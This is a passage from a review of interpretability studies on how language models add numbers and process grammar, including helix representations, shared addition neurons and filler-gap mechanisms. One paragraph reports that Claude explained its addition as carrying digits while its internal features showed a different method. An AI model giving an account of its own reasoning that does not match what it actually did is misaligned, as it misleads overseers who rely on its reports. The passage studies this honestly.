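Nikankin and colleagues classed 91 per cent of the top neurons as heuristics. They counted a neuron as a heuristic if the problems that most activated it overlapped enough with those predicted by a pattern on their list. They could not recognise a pattern in the remaining neurons.

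The researchers used two ablation tests to check whether the model relies on these patterns. In the first, they switched off all the neurons of a given heuristic type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The drop was only partial because some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their heuristic, and other heuristics support the same answer. In the second test, for each problem, they identified the heuristics that should apply and switched off the neurons that best fitted them. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics shouldn't apply.

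On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. However, the neurons' combined effect in favor of the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

The team also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The final set of heuristics built up gradually from step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The team saw no sign of a rule replacing memorised answers, which does happen in modular addition.

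This is good evidence that many partial patterns contribute to each answer. It is weaker evidence against an algorithm, because the classification describes when a neuron fires but not what causes it to fire. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 needs information about the last digits of both numbers. Since the tokens for 226 and 68 don't contain separate digits, the model must represent numbers in a form that makes the last digit available.

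### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, investigated that form in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers vary in two ways. One component grows steadily with the number, and others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The researchers added a period of 100 and modelled the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of nine values:

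a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, these values trace a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. With four, each number has a height and a position on four circles. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, leaving out whole turns, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | 95 |
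|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

The three short periods determine the last digit. The period of 100 roughly gives the value of the last two digits, and the linear component distinguishes numbers that share those digits, such as 95 and 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses these values, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on problems with the wrong first number and patched in the vector for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 on average. Patching in only what the nine-value helix formula predicts raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms and 6.13 for the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no similar effect, so the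 formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Similar tests supported the helix in the other two models.

The vector at the final position, where the answer appears, also fits a helix, but for a + b. At some layers of GPT-J, these nine values reproduced the vector's effect better than a general-purpose description with 27. Further patching suggested how the work is divided:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position.
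2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the helices by multiplying sines and cosines, as the clock algorithm does, but they couldn't isolate that computation. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may also use other methods. The helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, so the models' representations of numbers probably have further structure that addition doesn't need.

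### Periodic patterns in raw text

Repeating patterns alone don't show that a model can do arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including simple word vectors and a count of how often each number occurs in text. The count involves no model, and its peaks presumably arise because people write round numbers more often than nearby numbers.

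They then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. An LSTM trained on the same text had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored close to 0. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit had similar vectors on average, but individual vectors varied so much that the groups overlapped.

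The training text determined whether a transformer's code for numbers was usable. The peaks remained when researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one of the same overall frequency, but the probe fell to chance. The probe scored 28.8 when they kept sequences of numbers intact but moved them into unrelated passages. So the model learned remainders from the contexts in which numbers occur.

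Transformers trained only on addition didn't reliably learn a usable code for numbers. Those that added numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, developed near-perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. This format encourages such codes because each token of the answer is a sum that wraps round at 1,000. When every number and answer fitted in one token, the result depended on the random seed, and one run never generalised to new sums. In base 15, the useful remainders were those after division by 3, 5 and 15, so the periods in ordinary models reflect the decimal system rather than numbers in general.

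These results weaken arguments that rely on peaks alone, but not the evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, in which patching in the helix changed the models' answers.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same kind of sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers made of 30 million "features", units that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. They used the connections between active features to form hypotheses about how the model reaches an answer, then tested such hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

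For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- On the final-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer.

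Lindsey and colleagues call the features for pairs of digits a lookup table, and compare it to the addition table that people memorise. The table needs at most 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, while a full table of two-digit sums needs 10,000. A procedure that contains a lookup table can still be a compact rule. Written addition, for example, uses the same 100 entries for every column and carries between columns, so it works for numbers of any length.

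Claude's method doesn't extend so easily to larger numbers. The approximate path has to come within 5 of the true sum, or a different number with the right last digit will be closer. That is an error of about 5 per cent for a sum of 95, but only about half a per cent for 950. Larger numbers would require more precise estimates or extra tables for the other digits. The three models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied did worse on larger numbers, although they may not use Claude's method.

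When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features showed the same two active paths as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate part of training produced the circuits that add. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it follows a rule.

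Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for carrying directly. Linear probes trained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could detect almost perfectly by layer 19 whether a sum involved a carry, which Yan interprets as a sign of computation rather than memory. But the sum itself became readable at about the same depth, and its separate digits only later, around layer 28. In written addition, by contrast, each carry is needed to produce the next digit. The probes may detect the carry only because the model's internal vector already contains the sum, and Yan didn't alter the carry information to see whether the answer changed.

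### Addition in citations and star tables

Claude's digit table also operates in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations when the model had to predict the minute a measurement ended. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so the model predicted 45.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The lookup table therefore affects the model's output in this setting too.

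The model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, lead it to multiply the 9 by 3 and answer 27.

If the model stored citations, star tables and sums separately, it would need new entries for each setting. With a shared table, it only needs to recognise that a passage calls for addition and which numbers to add. The researchers don't know how the model recognises this, and doing so could itself take many stored patterns. They also describe their examples as selected successes. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

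### Six months after August

A stricter test of reuse is to move a result from one task to another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Language models represent the 12 months in a circle, so the model could instead have rotated half a turn from August.

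Researchers compared questions about months, weekdays and hours with ordinary sums. They used distributed alignment search to find the parts of the vector at the final position that carry each input and the answer. In all four tasks, the inputs were separately available just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the answer appeared and the inputs were harder to separate. The circular representation of months didn't appear at that position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it in the addition.

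The researchers then swapped the relevant parts of the vectors between tasks. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted number, with or without extra hundreds, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never gave a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both stand for March, but they led to different numbers after the swap, so the model hadn't yet converted them to months.

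The model sometimes added correctly but still gave the wrong answer. To find the month twenty months after October, it should add 20 and 10 to get 30, then convert 30 to June. When it got a months question wrong, inserting its internal result into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct total in 63 per cent of trials. A test of outputs alone would count these cases as failures of modular arithmetic, although the model had failed only at the conversion.

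In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP, do most of the layer's adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 include all the neurons that matter for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that matter for hours.

The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow on the circle for its group's period, and the arrow's length depends on the neuron's activation. The arrows in each group add up to one that points to the angle of the sum. Two of the neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and switching them off shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 14 to 13 and 15.

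This partly fills the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the two inputs through separate sets of weights, then multiply the two signals. In ordinary sums, however, all 28 respond to mixtures of both inputs, which makes their contributions harder to separate. The team didn't study how the model converts 14 to February, and the mechanism may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B.

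### Heuristics as parts of a code

The different accounts often describe the same property of an answer in different words. For 36 + 59, they correspond roughly as follows:

| Property of 95 | As a heuristic | As a position on the helix | As a feature in Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends in 5 | Result leaves 5 when divided by 10 | 180° on the circle of period 10 | "Sum ends in 5" |
| It is odd | Result is odd | 180° on the circle of period 2 | Part of "ends in 5" |
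| It is a little under 100 | Result lies in a certain range | 342° on the circle of period 100, plus height | "Sum is near 92" |

A neuron that fires for sums of 5, 15, 25 and so on could count as a heuristic under Nikankin and colleagues' classification and as part of a periodic code under Feucht and colleagues'. Finding heuristic neurons therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses an algorithm, just as finding that a person has memorized an addition table doesn't rule out that they use one. In small networks trained on modular addition, neurons with different activation patterns also fit one short formula.

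Researchers disagree about how much the neurons have in common. This matters because neurons that sample the same few waves can be described briefly, whereas neurons that each follow their own pattern have to be listed. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on GPT-J gives mixed evidence. They fitted the inputs of 4,587 important neurons with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the fitted values gave about 75 per cent of the accuracy of the real ones. The neurons therefore share a common form. But each one needed 27 fitted numbers, or about 124,000 numbers in total, while a plain table of the 10,000 two-digit sums takes only about 76,000 bits. The fit supports a periodic code but doesn't show that GPT-J's whole mechanism is shorter than a table. However, nobody was trying to find the shortest description, and Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons suggest that much shorter ones may exist for parts of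 the mechanism.

It is also hard to measure how the mechanism grows with the size of the numbers. In a single pass, these models can handle only numbers that have their own tokens, and they don't represent even those numbers uniformly. GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100, which suggests a separate representation for three-digit numbers. Larger numbers take several tokens, so the model must coordinate the parts. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a token for each digit might work differently, since the written method of addition depends on separating digits.

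Individual components in these models contribute to large groups of related sums, and changing those components alters the answers in predictable ways. This evidence rules out the possibility that the models add mainly by retrieving a separate stored answer for each problem.

### Symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) examined whether the heuristics depend on the form of the question. They compared equations such as "12 + 7 =", word problems and Python code in Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A compact set of neurons mattered in all three formats. Keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of Llama-3-8B's performance on addition and subtraction, as long as attention and the earlier layers remained intact.

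The models were much better at some formats than others. Llama-3-8B got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and copying shared neurons corrected 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

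Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. Their experiment clearly shows that the same neurons can carry the answer in each format. It is weaker evidence about how those neurons compute the answer, because activations copied from late layers of a successful run may already contain it. The original failure could have occurred earlier, when the model read the numbers or identified the operation.

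The neurons' heuristic labels also changed between formats. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three, although partial overlap was much higher. For addition, exact agreement was 53.9 per cent. The labels are better understood as approximate descriptions of neurons whose exact responses depend on context, because labels for fixed, independent rules should be more stable.

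### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Heuristics seem to explain more when models compare measurements. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, one can convert both to centimetres and compare 110 with 120. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven models from the Qwen and Olmo families on lengths and masses. For two quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

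(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers is 1.96 in base-10 logarithms, and the difference between the units is −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

Difficulty with close comparisons alone could come from noise in an exact method. The researchers therefore tested which information best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table gives the share of variance explained in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences between metric lengths, where "close comparisons" have totals between −0.2 and 0.2:

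| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| The exact differences in numbers and units | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

In close comparisons, the crude cues predicted the model's preferences far better than exact sizes did. When the larger number came with the smaller unit, the cues conflicted and the model made systematic errors.

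Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to change the model's answers. Swapping the parts of its vectors that carry the differences in numbers and units worked better than swapping the quantities on a common scale. An exact rule could also explain this result, because adding those two differences exactly would always give the right answer. The evidence for heuristics comes from the predictive test, where the model's preferences follow the direction of each difference more closely than its size.

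The researchers compared only the explanations they had listed and didn't trace a complete circuit. They also asked for immediate answers, so a model that first wrote out the conversion might behave differently. The helix gives a model an accurate way to add two numbers, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it uses an equally accurate method to combine a number with a unit.

### The claim that models are tables of shallow circuits

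*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) extends the lookup-table idea to everything language models do. It proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's. One rare task is "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules. GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers fits this prediction.

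The theory is about behaviour, and it depends on what counts as similar. Predicting the year of a citation doesn't look like adding 36 and 59, yet Claude uses the same digit table for both. If similarity means sharing a mechanism, the theory is compatible with rules that cover very different texts. If it means resembling earlier examples on the surface, it is hard to explain with the theory why a result can move between sums and months. Testing the theory would require defining similarity before seeing which tasks a model can do.

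A related claim from internet forums is that a language model is a vast table of circuits, each only a few steps deep. The model selects circuits by matching features of the text, and it can feed the output of one circuit into another. This would explain why models often seem to try one strategy after another instead of carrying out a long plan. The claim's proponent guessed that a model with a trillion parameters might hold up to a quadrillion overlapping circuits.

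The replies mostly accepted that the circuits are shallow but disputed the conclusions drawn from this. One objection was that shallow parts can be combined into any program, as logic gates are combined into a computer. Another was that people also rely on quick heuristics and a small short-term memory, and do their harder thinking by chaining quick steps together. Several commenters added that a model can do the same by writing out its reasoning, and that attention gives it access to its earlier internal states as well as the words it wrote. One commenter cited the number helix as evidence of something deeper than heuristics, and another replied that the comparable circuit for modular addition needs only one layer.

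The claim conflates being shallow with being a lookup table. The circuit for modular addition is shallow, but it is not a table of sums. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are also shallow, and the model uses them for sums, months, weekdays and hours.

The guess that a trillion-parameter model has a quadrillion circuits also counts against a table of separate entries. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per circuit. A model could have that many circuits only if nearly all of them were combinations of the same parts, and a description of those parts and how they combine could be far shorter than a list of the circuits.

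## How pretrained language models handle grammatical rules

Unlike the rule for addition, the rules of English grammar are disputed among linguists, some of whom think that speakers don't use rules at all. Many theories nevertheless derive several kinds of sentence from a single rule, so researchers can test whether a model handles those sentences with a single mechanism. If it does, a change to the model's activations that works on one kind should also work on the others. If the model stores a separate pattern for each kind, the change should work only on the kind researchers used to find it.

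### Fillers and gaps

The most studied case is the filler-gap dependency. In "What did the student make?", the object of "make" is "what", although English objects normally come after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "make" the gap. The phrase "the robot that the student made" has a gap in the same place, with "the robot" as its filler. Linguistic theories largely agree that the question and the phrase share much of their structure, even though they look different.

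A model's next prediction reveals whether it expects a gap. "I know who the man liked" can end there, so a full stop is likely. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, built pairs like this for seven constructions:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
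|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
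| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) |

They applied distributed alignment search to Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the version they used, the method learns a single direction a in the activation space. It takes the vector s from a sentence with a filler and the vector b from its partner without one, and replaces b with

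b + (s · a − b · a) a

This changes b only along a, one direction out of 2,048 in the smallest of the three models. If that direction encodes that a gap is due, the model should now end "I know that the man liked" with a full stop.

The score for a swap combines the odds before and after it. Suppose "him" is 100 times as likely as a full stop before the swap, and a full stop is 20 times as likely as "him" after it. The score is the natural logarithm of 100 × 20, or 7.6.

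In the main test, Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from six constructions and tried it on the seventh and on two controls. The first control was number agreement ("The boy that the man liked is", "The boys that the man liked are"), which links words about as far apart but involves no gap. The second contrasted verbs such as "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs such as "liked", which need an object. In this second control, the likely next tokens are again a full stop and "him", so a direction that merely made full stops more likely would work here too.

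The directions worked significantly better on the held-out constructions than on either control, at every position in one-clause sentences and nearly every position in two-clause ones. The models therefore represent a pending gap similarly across constructions, which would be unexpected if they stored a separate pattern for each one.

### Where the transfer weakens

Each construction had versions with an animate filler ("who") and an inanimate one ("what"). Transfer was stronger between sentences whose fillers matched in animacy, even within a single construction. An ideal rule would apply equally to every filler, and animacy plays no part in the usual account of English filler-gap sentences.

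Frequency also affected transfer. Directions learned on common constructions tended to work on other constructions, and rare constructions responded more to directions learned on others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, then reuses those mechanisms for similar rare ones. However, topicalisation received little transfer even though it is rare, and directions learned on relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, had little effect on the others. The researchers attribute both exceptions to structural differences from the other constructions. A separate analysis supports a role for similarity, but with only seven constructions, it is hard to separate its effects from those of frequency.

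The researchers also applied directions learned on one-clause sentences to sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the girl said that the man liked". The directions worked up to the first subject, became much less effective at the first verb, and recovered by the last verb. The drop could be evidence against a recursive rule, which should treat the inner clause like any other, or it may simply reflect that the one-clause training sentences had no verbs that introduce another clause, such as "said".

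Boguraev and colleagues allow for two explanations of this unevenness. The models may apply a rule noisily, or the categories may be just as fuzzy in people, in which case a clean rule is the wrong thing to look for.

### Three attention heads

A shared direction shows that the models represent the same information for several constructions, but different components could produce it in each one. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore examines individual attention heads and MLP layers using activation patching, which requires no training. The test sentences drew on a vocabulary of 4,275 words, with several possible fillers and next tokens for each construction. The controls were facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", in which the related words are a similar distance apart.

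In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads mattered for all seven constructions, especially three in the middle layers. Early MLP layers process the filler, the heads carry that information to the verb, and later MLP layers turn it into a prediction. The control showed a different pattern. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a mechanism shared across the constructions, although its location varied.

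Frequency affected how quickly this mechanism formed. Questions after "know" and "wonder" are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in one collection of English. Patching scores for questions after "know" were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000 in training, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Both constructions ended up using the same heads, so the number of examples can influence when a model learns a construction without giving that construction a separate mechanism.

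Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The model's preference for the grammatical sentence improved or held steady on filler-gap sentences, including types the researchers hadn't used to find the heads. It also improved on some other structures, such as agreement across an intervening relative clause. The heads may therefore do something more general than link fillers to gaps.

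The same method found no shared mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which fit only in certain contexts. "No student liked any" can start a sentence, but "The student liked any" usually can't. Questions, conditionals, superlatives and "only" also permit these words. Different heads and layers mattered across eight such contexts.

Linguists disagree about whether a single rule covers all these contexts, so the model's separate mechanisms don't necessarily mean that it lacks a rule it should have. One early theory explained all the contexts by the inferences they allow from a general term to a narrower one, as "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples". Later theories proposed several types of context, partly because questions don't fit this pattern. The model's mechanisms could correspond to several rules or to a list of contexts, and patching alone doesn't distinguish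 between the two.

Kumon and Yanaka also repeated the search for a single direction and found that directions learned with one vocabulary failed to generalise to sentences with another. Patching gave consistent results with both vocabularies. Learned interventions can fit incidental features of their training sentences. Changing the animacy also changes the words, so part of the animacy effect in the 2025 study may come from the search method. The evidence that constructions share a mechanism is more secure because patching supports it independently.

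The three heads are a compact part of the model, and another construction that used them wouldn't require more heads. It is less clear whether the MLP layers on either side are compact. They might recognise fillers by a general procedure or from a long list of partial patterns, and either would give the heads the same information.

### A child's share of text

Web-trained models see far more language than any person does. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) studied a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. The text included speech to children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. The paper compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalisation ("The author, the teacher liked"), which is almost absent from it.

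They learned a direction on one construction and tested it on both. The scores use the same scale as before. Drawing on earlier results for Pythia models, Desai and Nair treat scores near 0 as little or no effect and scores above 8 as strong:

| Direction learned on | Tested on | Score after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalisation | Topicalisation | 9.79 |
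| Topicalisation | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalisation | 6.21 |

The constructions only partly share a mechanism. Across training, scores within a construction averaged 1.33 higher than scores between constructions, and matching animacy added 0.67. The rare construction transferred better to the common one than the common one did to the rare one, contrary to Desai and Nair's prediction from the 2025 study. This difference disappeared when training continued beyond 100 million words.

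The four tests don't include an unrelated construction, such as number agreement, so they are weaker evidence than the Pythia study that the shared direction is specific to fillers. The researchers also warn that punctuation might have influenced the results, because the predicted tokens included full stops and question marks.

Desai and Nair's main conclusion is that people need some built-in biases specific to language. They infer this from the model learning filler-gap dependencies more slowly than children do. The model's score was about 3 after 10 million words, which corresponds to the input of children aged two to five, and strong effects appeared only after about 50 million. Children show sensitivity to these dependencies by 18 months. However, children also learn from sound, sight and social interaction, as Desai and Nair acknowledge, so the model's slower learning could partly reflect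 poorer input. Slow learning also doesn't show that a model ends up with a lookup table.

### Agreement and gaps across languages

If a grammatical mechanism is abstract, it might work in more than one language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models and 15 languages. It covered number agreement ("The men near the cabinet are"), pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and filler-gap dependencies. Not every language has all three phenomena; Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number.

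For each phenomenon, they learned a direction in one language and applied it in another. For example, a direction that separates singular from plural in English might change the Italian prediction from "è" ("is") to "sono" ("are"). This transfer was significantly stronger than in two controls. One control kept the sentences but replaced the correct next words with unrelated ones, such as pairing "The man beside the car" with "dog" and "The men beside the car" with "run". The other applied each direction to a different grammatical phenomenon.

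The team tested number agreement and filler-gap dependencies with grammatical continuations different from those used in training, to check whether the directions had captured only that certain words are translations of each other. Transfer remained broadly above the controls.

Here too, transfer was weaker between languages whose syntax differed more, at all nine sentence positions tested. Language family alone didn't explain this pattern. Languages with similar syntax also tend to have related vocabulary and shared tokens, and these influences can't be separated in this data. However, transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts.

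In mGPT, the one model with public training data, languages more similar to the others tended to show more transfer in both directions. The correlations were 0.59 for number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for filler-gap dependencies. The amount of training text in a language was a much weaker predictor for number (0.23) and filler-gap dependencies (0.20), and a slightly weaker one for gender (0.72). Each correlation is based on 13 languages or fewer.

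Boguraev and colleagues point out that the method finds a grammatical feature rather than the whole mechanism that uses it. Arabic, for example, has a dual form for exactly two things as well as a singular and a plural. A direction for number found in English might work less well in Arabic, but the experiment wouldn't show how the model handles the dual. The feature can be compact even if the model needs many heuristics to compute or apply it, as with Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

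### German definite articles

A study of German reached a less favourable conclusion about rules. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, examined the singular forms of "the", which depend on a noun's gender and its case, the marking of its role in the sentence:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
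| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The same German article can mark unrelated combinations of gender and case. "Der" is masculine in the nominative but feminine in the dative and genitive. A model that uses gender and case should distinguish these uses, while one that relies on associations with the word itself may not.

The researchers used GRADIEND, a method that looks for changes to a model's weights rather than its activations. For the switch between feminine "die" and masculine "der" in the nominative, it works roughly as follows:

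1. Hide the article in a sentence such as "Die Frau schläft" ("The woman is sleeping").
2. Compute two gradients, which show how each weight affects the model's loss when the target is the correct article, "die", and when it is the wrong one, "der".
3. Train an encoder to compress the gradient for the wrong article into one number between −1 and 1, and a decoder to turn that number into the difference between the two gradients.
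4. Use the decoder's output to adjust the model's weights, then measure the probability of every article in all 12 cells.

The training data also include sentences from the other cells, with the correct article as both targets. The gradient difference is then zero, which trains the decoder not to change those cells.

Suppose an adjustment makes the model favour the German masculine article "der" over the feminine "die" in the nominative. If the adjustment affects a rule that applies only to the nominative, nothing should change in the dative. If it affects a general rule for gender, feminine "der" should become less likely in the dative and masculine "dem" more likely. If it affects associations with the word "der", "der" should become more likely in the dative too.

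In five of the six models, "der" became more likely for feminine nouns in both the dative and the genitive. The exception was the largest, a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters. The overall pattern was mixed, because other changes matched a gender rule, such as a higher probability of "des" for masculine nouns in the genitive.

The researchers adjusted GermanBERT to favour "die" over "der", learning the adjustment from feminine nouns in the accusative and genitive. It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive, 1.40 in the feminine dative and 0.66 in the masculine nominative, which differs from the training examples in both gender and case. In text without clues to the article, the probability rose by 0.18 points.

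The team also compared the 1,000 weights that each adjustment changed most. Among adjustments that switched the same two words, the largest overlap in each group averaged 75 to 90 per cent across the models. In a control group whose adjustments involved different words, the largest overlap averaged 39 per cent.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models don't use a strictly rule-based encoding and at least partly rely on memorised associations. The results are evidence against a model with entirely separate weights for each combination of gender and case, but weaker evidence against one that first determines gender and case and then selects a word. The second kind of model still needs weights that produce "der", and strengthening those could make "der" more likely for every combination. Similarly, adjustments that switch the same words may overlap because they change the same output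 weights.

German articles also follow a small table, with 12 cells and six different words. A compact system would store each noun's gender and use this table for every noun. For 10,000 nouns, it would store 10,000 genders and 12 cells, while a system that stored a separate article for every noun in every case would need 40,000 entries. The experiment doesn't test which of these systems a model has, because it varies gender and case but doesn't compare familiar nouns with new ones.

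Drechsel and colleagues list other limits. The method detects only mechanisms that a single, scalable change to the weights can affect, so it could miss a rule spread across many contexts. They kept the adjustments small enough to preserve at least 99 per cent of the model's general language score, so most probabilities changed by less than one percentage point. The software labelled gender and case correctly in 82 per cent of a hand-checked sample. Models that read only from left to right needed an added classifier, because a German article depends on the noun after it. The researchers also don't know whether larger models or other parts of grammar would behave the same way.

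### The case for explicit rules

Many generative grammarians hold that language depends on explicit rules that build hierarchical structures. Johnsen (2025) explains in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* that they have traditionally inferred those rules from contrasts between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Johnsen asked GPT-4 to rate such sentences in English and Norwegian. It made no errors on questions that require the main clause's auxiliary to move to the front. For sentences with two joined clauses that share a filler, it gave the expected ratings for 83 per cent of English items but only 29 per cent of Norwegian ones.

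A model that does poorly when asked to judge whether sentences are grammatical may still have a grammar. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about grammar. Similarly, the probabilities of models without instruction training can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even though these models can't answer questions about them.

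The dispute intensified after *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) rejected both the view that models don't really learn language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. Critics who replied included Bolhuis and colleagues, who called models "useless for linguistics" and contrasted the models' use of probabilities with a human system that "recursively generates hierarchical thought structures". In a 2024 survey of 79 researchers in language processing, 39 per cent thought that explicit symbolic rules were required.

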